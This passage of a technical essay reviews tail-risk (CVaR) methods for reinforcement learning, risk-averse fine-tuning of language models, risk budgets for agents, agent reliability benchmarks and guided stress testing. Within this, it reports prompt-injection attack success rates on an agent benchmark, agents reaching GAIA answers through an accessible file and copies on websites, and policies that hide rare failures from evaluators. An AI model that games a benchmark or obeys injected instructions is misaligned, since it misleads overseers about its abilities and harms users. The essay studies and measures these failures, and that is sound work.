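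*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses a critic whose outputs are evenly spaced in probability. With I outputs, the lowest predicts the return at the 1/(2I) level. A critic with 50 outputs starts at the 1% level, where agent B's return is 1.10. It could be exactly right at every level it predicts and still miss B's disaster. The critic would need more than 500 outputs for at least one to fall within the disaster.

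Luo and Delage combine this critic with the CVaR policy gradient. CVaR is the average of the VaR over all levels up to α, so a method that improves the VaR at randomly chosen levels in the tail also aims to improve the CVaR. The VaR also has a valid step-by-step update, so every episode can contribute to training.

The comparison used three tasks with a known cautious solution and only 20 episodes per update. In a maze, the short route crossed a square with a very noisy reward. The plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the combined method learned to take the longer, safer route. In a lunar-lander game with noisy rewards on the right half of the ground, only the combined method landed on the left almost always.

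These tasks are easier than detecting a hidden tail risk. The noise is symmetric and large, and the agent encounters it every time it enters the risky area, so a few visits reveal it. There is also no proof yet that the VaR part of the method converges from an arbitrary starting point.

### Few useful episodes and blindness to success

The CVaR gradient discards most of its data. With α = 1%, it uses only the worst 1% of episodes, or four in a batch of 400. Importance sampling can recover some of the lost efficiency. Tamar and colleagues tested this on Tetris with α = 1% and 200 games per update, which left only two games in the tail. They sampled bad games more often and weighted them less to compensate, which more than doubled the speed of convergence.

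The discarded episodes may also include the ones most worth learning from. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness to success" and demonstrate it with a maze. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 points for reaching a target. A short route passes a post where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a fee averaging 32 points.

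The short route has the better average return because the fee averages only 6.4 points per crossing. In the worst 5% of crossings, however, the fee averages about 76 points, so the long route has the better CVaR at that level. During CVaR training, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but the algorithm never learned from those episodes because none of them was among the worst 5%.

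In most updates, every episode in the tail ended at −32, with the agent reaching neither the guard nor the target. When all returns in the tail are equal, every weight R − v is zero and the policy doesn't change. Greenberg and colleagues prove that bigger batches make this stall harder to escape. If a quarter of episodes tie for the lowest return, then with α = 5% and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

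The solution starts training at α = 100%, the plain average, and gradually lowers α over the first 80% of training. On its own, this schedule taught the agent to take the short route, because early training rewarded the average. The full method therefore adds a sampler that learns which conditions produce bad returns and creates them more often, here by changing the guard's frequency and fee. The sampler alone didn't work either, because training still ignored the agent's successes. With both the schedule and the sampler, the agent learned the long route.

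The combination also helped in a driving game where the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. At α = 1%, the new method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare crashes of an agent trained for average performance. The standard CVaR method did worse than average-based training, even on CVaR.

Both changes help with losses that a developer has already thought of. The sampler can make guards or hard braking more common because Greenberg and colleagues made them adjustable settings in the simulator. It can't make a sensor failure more common if the simulator doesn't include one.

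### Why the best action can depend on past rewards

An agent that maximises its average return can ignore what it has already earned, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. This isn't true of an agent that maximises CVaR. Suppose an agent loses 20 points through bad luck early in 5% of episodes. Every episode then reaches the same choice between a safe action that earns 1 point and a gamble that is equally likely to earn 6 or lose 2.

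| Rule | CVaR, 10% |
|---|---|
| Always play safe | −9.0 |
| Always gamble | −10.0 |
| Gamble only after the early loss | −8.5 |

After the early loss, the episode will be among the worst 10% whatever the agent does, so only its average return matters, and the gamble has the higher average. Without the early loss, the worst 10% would contain returns of −2 if the agent gambled and 1 if it took the safe action. A policy trained on CVaR may therefore take more risk after an episode has gone badly, which a developer may not expect from a cautious agent.

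The example also shows that CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning that the plan with the best CVaR at the start may not have the best CVaR partway through. After the early loss, the remaining reward has a 10% CVaR of −2 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action. An agent that recalculated at this point would abandon the better plan.

The usual solution is to include the running total of rewards in the state, which is the information the policy receives before it acts. For a fixed b, training is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The agent gets no reward until the end, when it receives a penalty equal to its shortfall below b. But a single signal at the end slows learning. To address this, Luo and Delage describe return capping, which rewards each step by the change in the running total but stops counting gains above b. This method requires a good estimate of the best policy's VaR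 in advance. In their maze, it produced high returns but did not find the cautious route in every run.

Policies without a running total can still be useful. Tamar and colleagues trained a Tetris player without one, although they note that the best possible policy might need it.

Another approach keeps a changing risk level in the state and solves the problem backwards, one step at a time. Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that a popular version of it can return a suboptimal policy, despite earlier claims that it was correct. At each step, the method divides the bad tail among the possible next situations in the most harmful way. The policy should be the best one against its own worst division, but the calculation in effect lets the agent choose its actions after seeing the division, which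 can make the answer too optimistic. More computation won't fix this, because the error is in the equation. Hau and colleagues prove that a similar decomposition does work for VaR, which is why Luo and Delage could build on it.

The error doesn't affect policy gradients that use whole-episode returns, or methods that track the running total. It matters most to developers who chose the step-by-step method because it seemed to guarantee the best policy.

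### When the data never contain the loss

All of these methods estimate the tail from sampled episodes, so, like the average, they miss any loss that doesn't occur in the sample. If a batch of agent B's episodes contains no disaster, B's estimated CVaR is 1.10 at every α, which is better than agent A's.

Each training method then fails differently. All the returns are equal, so the CVaR gradient is zero and does not discourage B's behaviour. A distributional critic learns that every quantile is 1.10. A CVaR limit can even be harmful. The measured cost is below the limit, so λ falls towards zero, and training then maximises the average return in the loss-free data, which favours B, while the developer sees a satisfied safety constraint throughout.

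Once the loss appears, CVaR at 1% gives it 100 times the weight it has in the average, which makes CVaR better than ordinary training when the average is the wrong summary. A smaller α gives the loss even more weight but doesn't make it appear any sooner.

### Fine-tuning language models on their worst responses

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model, trained on people's choices between responses, scores what the language model writes, and training raises the average score. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. *Risk-Averse Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2024) replaces the average with CVaR. The method ranks sampled responses and updates the model on the low-scoring ones, using a single α that the developer chooses before training.

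Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input, so an operator can choose a more cautious setting without retraining. In each round, the algorithm picks a prompt and a value of α, and the model writes several responses. A second, smaller network predicts the threshold b for that prompt and α. Training adjusts both networks to increase the value given by Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

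Liu and colleagues tried three ways of supplying α. Writing it into the prompt gave the weakest control. Using it to adjust the model's last layer or its attention layers, which determine how each word draws on the others, worked better. The attention version added 1% to the parameter count and 8% to training time.

Training used α values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and testing used levels in between. The table gives CVaR scores on a harmfulness task for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Higher scores are safer.

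| Model | CVaR, 20% | CVaR, 40% | CVaR, 60% | CVaR, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Earlier method, α = 90% | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Earlier method, α = 10% | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Earlier method, separate model for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

Training on the tail made a large difference. The model trained at α = 90%, which is close to training on the average, scored much lower over the worst 20% of responses than the one trained at α = 10%. The benefit of an adjustable α is less clear. The adjustable model beat the fixed model at α = 10% by 0.02 to 0.06, but scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The gap was larger on a task that rewarded positive film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 at the 80% level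 and the fixed one scored 0.79, although the standard deviations were 0.20 and 0.25.

These scores come from each task's reward or cost model, so they are not independent of the training signal. A model that had learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes would also do well on the test. Liu and colleagues therefore used a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, to rate the responses for safety. On the harmfulness task, the adjustable model beat the original essentially every time, and the separately trained models slightly beat the adjustable one, with win rates of 52.5% to 56.4%. This supports the claim that fine-tuning made responses safer. But a win rate does not show how bad the worst responses are, so the evidence that the tail improved still depends on the original scorer.

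The smallest α in training was 10%, so a response that occurs once in 1,000 attempts makes up only a hundredth of the tail. The objective calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so it covers rare bad responses to a given prompt but not rare bad prompts. Suppose a model always scores 1.10 on 999 prompts and −98.90 on the remaining one. The CVaR for each prompt equals its only score, so the objective is 1.00 at every α, the same as the plain average. Pooling all the responses before averaging the worst 1% would give −8.90.

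### Risk budgets for agents at work

A tail measure can also restrain an agent after training. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and check each step against a risk budget shared across the whole task. Before the agent takes an action, the system samples 200 possible outputs and scores the risk of each. If a weighted average of the riskiest 5% exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and asks for another, up to about three times, before stopping with a safe default reply.

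The scores combine fixed rules with a rating from another language model. Under the rules, a low-risk tool call that only reads data uses 0.4 of a total budget of 20. A critical action that cannot be undone and sends something outside the organisation would use about 48, so the system would block it even at the start of a task.

Pan and colleagues tested the system with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the user's request (direct injection) or into material that the agent reads while working (indirect injection). The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Agent Security Bench, a public benchmark, averaged over four language models.

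| Version | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.9 | 48.6 |
| Full system | 45.2 | 29.7 |
| Average risk instead of the tail | 78.9 | 46.8 |
| Tail without extra weight on the worst samples | 62.5 | 38.7 |
| One sample instead of 200 | 75.5 | 45.3 |
| No budget | 85.5 | 55.0 |

When the average replaced the tail measure, the system gave almost no protection. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the tail measure matters, but two other rows are puzzling. Under the published settings, the weights on the riskiest samples differ by only about 5%, so removing the weights should have had little effect. Removing the budget should have given results close to those with no defence, but attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. Either the modified versions differed in ways that the paper does not describe, or the results are noisier than they appear.

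The benchmark measures attack success itself, so these results don't depend on the system's risk scorer. However, the curves that Pan and colleagues present as evidence of a smaller tail do appear to depend on it. They recorded the cost of each step under every defence with "the same risk scorer", and a system that blocks whatever this scorer rates as risky will naturally get good ratings from it.

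They also report error rates for the scorer on another benchmark, AgentDojo, but these don't provide a separate check. With GPT-4o, the rate of missed risks equaled the attack success rate (3.93%), and the rate of false alarms equaled the share of ordinary tasks the agent failed to complete (36.68%).

The tests involve deliberate attacks, which can be far more common in a benchmark than accidents are in ordinary work. The system also draws its 200 outputs from the agent's own language model. If a harmful output has a 0.1% chance, a set of 200 will include it only about 18% of the time. If the harm depends on information the model doesn't have, such as the fact that a name points to the live database instead of a test copy, all 200 outputs may look harmless.

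## Experiments that measure the worst episodes of trained agents

Tetteh and Fleming measured both the average cost and the worst episodes of trained policies in Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of simulated robot tasks that produce a cost as well as a reward at every step. In the navigation tasks, a small robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box, and receives a cost for each step that breaks a safety rule, such as entering a hazard. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated legged body learns to run and receives one unit of cost for each step above a speed limit.

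An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the budget of 25 lets a robot break one rule about 2.5% of the time. Tetteh and Fleming ran each finished policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost episodes to get its CVaR at 10%. They called the policy tail-safe if that figure was 25 or less.

### Five standard methods in navigation

The first test covered five standard methods that all try to keep the average cost within the budget. SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each add a multiplier like λ to a common training algorithm. CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each policy update instead.

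| Task | Method | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR of cost, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
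| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth of episodes used between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The mean is also over the budget in eight of the nine rows.

CPO on PointGoal1 is the exception. It passes with a mean cost of 19, but its worst ten episodes out of a hundred average 139. Those ten account for about 1,390 of the total cost of 1,900, and the other 90 average less than 6.

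A later test on PointPush1 was even more lopsided, with a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204, so nearly all the cost fell in the worst ten episodes. Tetteh and Fleming give the ratio as 10.2, but the excess over ten must come from rounding, because the worst tenth of episodes can't average more than ten times the mean when costs are never negative.

Neither policy is a good example of a hidden tail-risk strategy, because neither did its task well. CPO's return was about a ninth of what three other methods achieved, and the PointPush1 policy's return was −0.1, so a developer comparing returns wouldn't have chosen either one.

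### Four kinds of stronger constraint

Perhaps the standard methods failed only because they limit the wrong quantity. Tetteh and Fleming tried four alternatives on tasks with many hazards:

- Feasibility gating trains a critic to predict the worst violation still to come. The policy pursues reward where the prediction is good and tries to reduce the predicted violation everywhere else.
- Budget as state gives the policy the fraction of its budget that remains. Once the budget runs out, a penalty replaces the reward.
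- A tail-driven multiplier adjusts λ using the last ten training episodes. One version uses their CVaR at 10%, which for ten episodes is just the single worst one. Another uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A quantile critic predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost for each action, and the policy pays a penalty based on the worst of them.

The experiments used 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, each with one random seed. Seventeen of the PointGoal1 policies, including one without constraints, also have the standard measurements from 100 episodes.

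With all four approaches, return fell towards zero as the penalty grew, while CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. TRPO-Lagrangian had reached a CVaR of 110 on this task with a return of 25.7, so the stronger constraints lowered return and still produced a worse tail. On PointButton1, the two approaches tested had returns near zero and a CVaR of 200 to 420.

A robot can earn nothing and still accumulate hundreds of units of cost. In the highest-cost navigation episodes that Tetteh and Fleming plotted, the cost built up over long stretches rather than in one collision. A robot that drifts into a hazard and then barely moves would produce this pattern, although they did not test for it. They suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to cross, so that a penalty on danger also penalises the task. They say the experiment doesn't settle the cause.

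### Keeping the tail small without losing the return

A policy can always lower its cost by not doing the task, so Tetteh and Fleming count a tail as controllable only if some policy meets the limit and still earns a return comparable to that of policies with worse tails.

OQ-SAC, a method built to look for such policies, predicts 16 quantiles of future cost and penalises the average of the worst four. While gathering data, it also shifts its actions slightly towards those that look promising under optimistic estimates. The experiments compared it with two standard methods on four locomotion and four navigation tasks. Each cell in the table gives the return, then the CVaR of cost at 10%.

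| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 358 | −0.2 / 475 | 5.5 / 297 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 397 | −2.6 / 245 | 7.0 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 468 | −0.3 / 331 | 4.0 / 419 |
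| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 204 | 0.0 / 76 | 0.6 / 396 |

The first four rows are the locomotion tasks. OQ-SAC reduced the cost to zero on HalfCheetah, with about 12% less return than SAC-Lagrangian. It was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the remaining run had a CVaR of 28.3. No method came close to being tail-safe on the navigation tasks.

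The table's averages over training runs hide some failures, just as an average over episodes can hide a bad episode. PPO-Lagrangian's CVaR on Hopper averages 18, which is within the budget, yet at least one of its three training runs exceeded 25. The same is true of its result on Ant. These failures matter because an operator deploys a single trained policy, which may come from a bad run.

The tail measure was unnecessary for the locomotion results. When Tetteh and Fleming made OQ-SAC penalise the average predicted cost instead of the worst quarter, it stayed tail-safe on both tasks they tried, HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper its return rose from 877 to 1,246. Giving a standard method a stricter target for its average cost also worked in some single runs. SAC-Lagrangian with a target of 10 instead of 25 had a CVaR of zero on HalfCheetah, but its return was only 1,693.

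An agent can have a safe tail and still perform poorly. On Ant, WCSAC, an earlier method that penalises an estimate of the tail, had a CVaR of 4.5, well within the budget, but its return was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC.

A speed limit may be an easier rule to follow. A running robot can obey it in every episode by staying just below the limit, while a navigating robot needs a different route for each layout. But each locomotion task had at least one method that succeeded, and no method succeeded on any navigation task, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from other differences between the two groups.

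### Safe episodes that also earn high returns

Tetteh and Fleming propose a more general indicator, the share of a policy's episodes that are both safe (within budget) and high in return. They ran selected OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. On HalfCheetah, every episode was safe, with a median return of 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% were safe, with a median return of 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

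This pattern follows partly from the definitions. If the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 have an average cost of 25 or less, the lowest cost among those ten must be 25 or less, so at least 91 episodes are within budget. A tail-safe policy with a high return will therefore nearly always have frequent safe episodes with high returns. Tetteh and Fleming describe the link as an association, not a condition that guarantees control. The link would be more useful if people could use it to predict whether a tail-safe policy exists before finding one.

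They made a start by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | CVaR of cost, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

With eight hazards, the safe third of episodes earned as much as the rest, so it was possible to be safe and succeed in at least some layouts. The table can't show whether a better policy could do both in nearly all of them.

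The policy with one hazard comes closest to a hidden tail-risk strategy. It had the highest return in the table, and 90 of its 100 episodes were within the cost budget of 25. The worst ten episodes averaged 1.6 times the budget. The mean cost over all 100 episodes was very probably under the budget, because it would have been only 26.6 even if the other 90 had each had a cost of exactly 25.

The policy with two hazards had the most episodes within budget but a far worse tail. Only six episodes exceeded the budget, and they must have averaged at least 177 to produce a CVaR of 116.2. Its return was also close to zero, unlike the returns with one and four hazards. One training run is not enough to tell whether this was due to bad luck or the setting.

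### Ten tail episodes and three training runs

Most of these results come from only three training runs, and they often varied considerably between runs. For example, SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR on HalfCheetah averaged 597 with a standard deviation of 425. The episodes from different runs can't be pooled into one larger test, because each run produces a different policy.

Within a run, CVaR at 10% depends on only the ten worst episodes, so the test will usually miss a one-in-1,000 disaster, just as it would miss agent B's loss. Suppose an agent that breaks a rule at every step of the disaster incurs a cost of 1,000, and all other episodes cost nothing. A test that includes the disaster gives a CVaR of 100, but the true figure is 10. In a much longer test, the estimate would approach 10, which is well within the budget, so the policy would pass unless the evaluator also used a smaller α.

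The tests also used each policy's average action instead of sampling actions, which many policies do during training. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it leaves out any rare loss caused by the policy's own randomness.

### Tail measures that disagree about network defence

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* shows more clearly what happens when evaluators have several measures of a bad outcome. Its agents defend a simulated company network in teams of five against a scripted attacker for 500 steps. One of their strongest actions is to restore a compromised computer, which takes it offline. The study sets a budget of 50 restorations per episode.

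The table covers an agent that does nothing, one that acts at random, and three trained designs. The plain design reads its observations as a list of numbers, while the graph designs also represent how computers connect to one another.

| Agent | Episodes | Mean return | CVaR of return, 10% | Catastrophic episodes | Episodes over restoration budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 140 | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0% |
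| Random | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% | 100% |
| Plain | 200 | −3,937 | −6,226 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Graph | 600 | −3,979 | −5,864 | 3.5% | 100% |
| Graph with cost limits | 600 | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0% | 0.3% |

The graph design is the one mentioned earlier with the best CVaR but the most catastrophes. The two measures can rank designs differently because CVaR averages the lowest returns (the simulator's scores for the defence), while an episode counts as catastrophic if its average alert level exceeds 8, whatever its return.

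The study also repeated the graph design with two longer training runs. CVaR was almost unchanged at −5,848, but the catastrophic rate rose to 6.3%, or about 38 episodes in 600. A developer who tracked only CVaR would have missed this increase.

These figures may partly describe agents that were still learning, because the number of episodes in each trained row matches the length of training. The worst tenth could therefore include many early episodes.

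Adding cost limits reduced restorations from an average of 355 per episode to 15.5, and only two episodes in 600 went over the budget. The study argues that the lower return is a necessary tradeoff because a company couldn't deploy a defender that keeps taking its computers offline. But on the measures in the table, the constrained agent has no advantage over an agent that does nothing, which has a higher mean return and a better CVaR, never exceeds the budget and, like the constrained agent, had no catastrophic episodes.

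The idle agent's results also raise doubts about whether the alert level measures damage well. An unopposed attacker should do at least as much harm as one facing a trained defender, yet the idle agent had no catastrophic episodes.

Another design in the study trained only on the worst tenth of episodes in each batch. This was meant to improve CVaR, but the design's CVaR was −6,509, worse than the plain design's, and 9% of its episodes were catastrophic. The result comes from a single run of 100 episodes, and the study suggests that it had not yet trained on enough varied episodes for the reweighting to help.

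### Repeated runs of language-model agents

Tests of language-model agents usually run each task once. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times and adding variations. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, contains 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where agents can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

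They divide reliability into consistency, robustness and predictability, and score safety separately.

For consistency, they compare the outcomes, actions and resources used across the five runs. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)².

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three out of five. An agent that always fails scores 1 because the score is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

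Robustness is tested by rewording each task in five ways, changing the format of the tools and data, and making tools fail with a probability of 20%. The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under these conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. Predictability is tested by asking the agent after each task how confident it is and comparing its stated confidence with the results.

Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are. Another language model reads the record of each run and rates any violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The score is

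1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations).

Although this score measures safety separately, it is still an average and can hide rare harms. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The score also gives serious mistakes and disasters the same top weight of 1, much as clipping gives all large losses the same size.

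### Reliability against accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved greatly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording the instructions still affected some of them considerably.

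The difference between what an agent can do and what it does every time matters most when nobody checks its work. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores and has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

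Across the 15 agents on the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because reliability starts high and can't exceed 1. The gap to a perfect reliability score shrinks from 0.31 for the least reliable agent to 0.13 for the most reliable. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. The leaderboard supports the claim that accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability, but the two have tended to rise together.

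The agents are poor at recognising which tasks they have failed. An agent reported higher confidence in a success than in a failure between 54% and 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking an agent how sure it is would therefore be a weak safeguard against rare mistakes.

Recent models break rules less often than earlier ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common kind was incorrect charges and refunds. The agent ranked second for reliability still broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, although its overall safety score was 0.97.

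The update also corrected an error in the February preprint. The original formula for outcome consistency overestimated the variation between runs, so any task without five identical outcomes scored zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

The Princeton researchers also found that agents could get the GAIA answers. A file the agents could access contained them, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy. Copying the answers would raise an agent's accuracy, and doing so every time would also make it look very consistent. For the final version of the study, the researchers removed the answers from the file, hid the benchmark's name and blocked the common websites that hosted copies.

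### A consistent gamble

Repeated runs are good at exposing occasional slips, such as a coding agent sometimes failing to check for a backup, but an agent that never checks will behave identically in all five runs. If a backup exists in the test, that agent succeeds every time and gets the top score for outcome consistency. A hidden tail-risk strategy can therefore make an agent look more reliable than an honest but erratic one.

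Repeating tasks also adds less variety than running new ones. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and if none contained a serious violation, the usual bound would put the violation rate below about 2.3%. That bound is valid only if the runs are independent draws from the agent's future work, but these runs repeat the same 26 situations. They therefore provide good evidence about those situations and much weaker evidence about others.

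Rewording tasks and breaking tools change the situation only in ways the evaluators chose in advance. The evaluators also report robustness as a change in accuracy, so an agent that completes a task by a riskier route after a tool fails gets the same credit as one that finds a safe alternative. Rabanser and colleagues note that turning off the models' deliberate randomness may overestimate reliability in settings where an agent needs that randomness to perform well.

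The safety-critical industries that inspired the study work with much smaller probabilities. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that this target is met through flying alone would take about three billion hours without such an error. Aviation engineers also work out how individual failures could happen and assign a probability to each, which requires knowledge of the system beyond a record of its scores.

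## Stress tests that search simulators for failures

Most episodes in a random test use conditions that the agent handles easily. In a simulator, an evaluator can choose the conditions instead, and a good choice may expose in a few dozen episodes a failure that random testing would take 100,000 to find. It is hard to know which conditions to choose, because an agent that almost never fails provides very little information to guide the search.

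### A predictor trained on weaker versions of the agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a small neural network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting condition. They used records of the agent's own early training, which developers already have, because agents fail far more often at that stage. The network also receives the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, which helps it distinguish dangerous starting conditions from poor versions of the agent.

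The search then has three steps:

1. Draw a large number of starting conditions at random, without running the agent.
2. Run the agent only from the start with the highest predicted failure probability.
3. Repeat with a new draw until the agent fails.

One set of agents had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a variety of starting poses, and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. Another set drove a simulated racing car around tracks of different shapes, and failed if the car hit a wall. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure. Each figure is the median of five agents, with the range in brackets.

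| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |

Random testing would take 77 hours to find a failure in the median humanoid agent, while guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A developer who ran 10,000 random episodes of that agent would have a 91% chance of seeing no failure.

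A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had made the agent fail during training. It took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent. It found no failures in one agent, which had learned to handle all of those starting conditions but still failed from others. The predictor did better because it could identify dangerous starting conditions that the agent had never encountered.

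### From one failure to a failure rate

On the humanoid task, the search found a failure in 33 episodes, but each episode began from the most dangerous of 10,000 poses, so this doesn't mean that the agent fails 3% of the time. One failure is enough for a developer who wants to fix it, but an operator deciding whether to deploy the agent also needs to know how often it will happen.

Importance sampling can use a test that oversamples dangerous starting conditions to estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. It weights each failure by the probability of its starting conditions in ordinary use divided by their probability in the test.

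Suppose that 1% of agent B's starts are dangerous and lead to its large loss 9% of the time, while the other 99% lead to it once in 10,000 episodes. Overall, B loses about once in 1,000 episodes, as before. An evaluator runs 20,000 episodes, half from each kind of start, and gets the expected number of losses:

- The dangerous starts produce 900 losses, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, for a total of 18.
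- The ordinary starts produce one loss, with a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

The raw loss rate is 901 in 20,000, or 4.5%. The weighted rate is 19.98 in 20,000, or 0.1%, which is correct.

To see why this works in general, let P(x) be the probability of start x in ordinary use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the chance that the agent fails from it. The average weighted failure count per episode is

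Σ Q(x) × f(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) f(x),

which is the true failure probability, p. Q cancels out, so the estimate is right on average for any Q that includes every start from which the agent can fail.

The choice of Q does affect how much the estimate varies from one test to the next. The variance per episode is

Σ P(x)² f(x)/Q(x) − p².

At the best Q, moving a little testing from one start to another can't reduce this sum. Extra testing of start x reduces the sum at a rate of P(x)² f(x)/Q(x)², so this rate must be the same for every start. The evaluator should therefore choose Q(x) in proportion to P(x)√f(x), which is how often the start occurs times the square root of its failure probability.

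Using the failure probability itself, with Q proportional to P(x) f(x), gives the same variance as plain random testing, because the sum in the variance equals p in both cases. The table shows the effect for agent B, whose true loss rate is 0.1%.

| How the evaluator chooses starts | Share of dangerous starts | Standard error after 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| As they occur | 1% | 0.10% |
| Square root of the failure probability | 23% | 0.04% |
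| Half and half | 50% | 0.05% |
| Failure probability itself | 90% | 0.10% |

When 90% of episodes begin from dangerous starts, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of including a loss from an ordinary start. Most tests would give an estimate of 0.09%, which is slightly too low, and the roughly one in 100 that include such a loss would give about 1.1%.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know f and uses the predictor's estimate instead. A poor estimate makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the predictor never assigns zero probability to a start that can fail. Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it took to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time. On the humanoid task, guided testing needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. On the driving task, it needed 750, compared with 11,000.

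These savings are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, where guided search was about 3,100 times faster on the humanoid task. A search can stop at the first failure, but an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes to the total.

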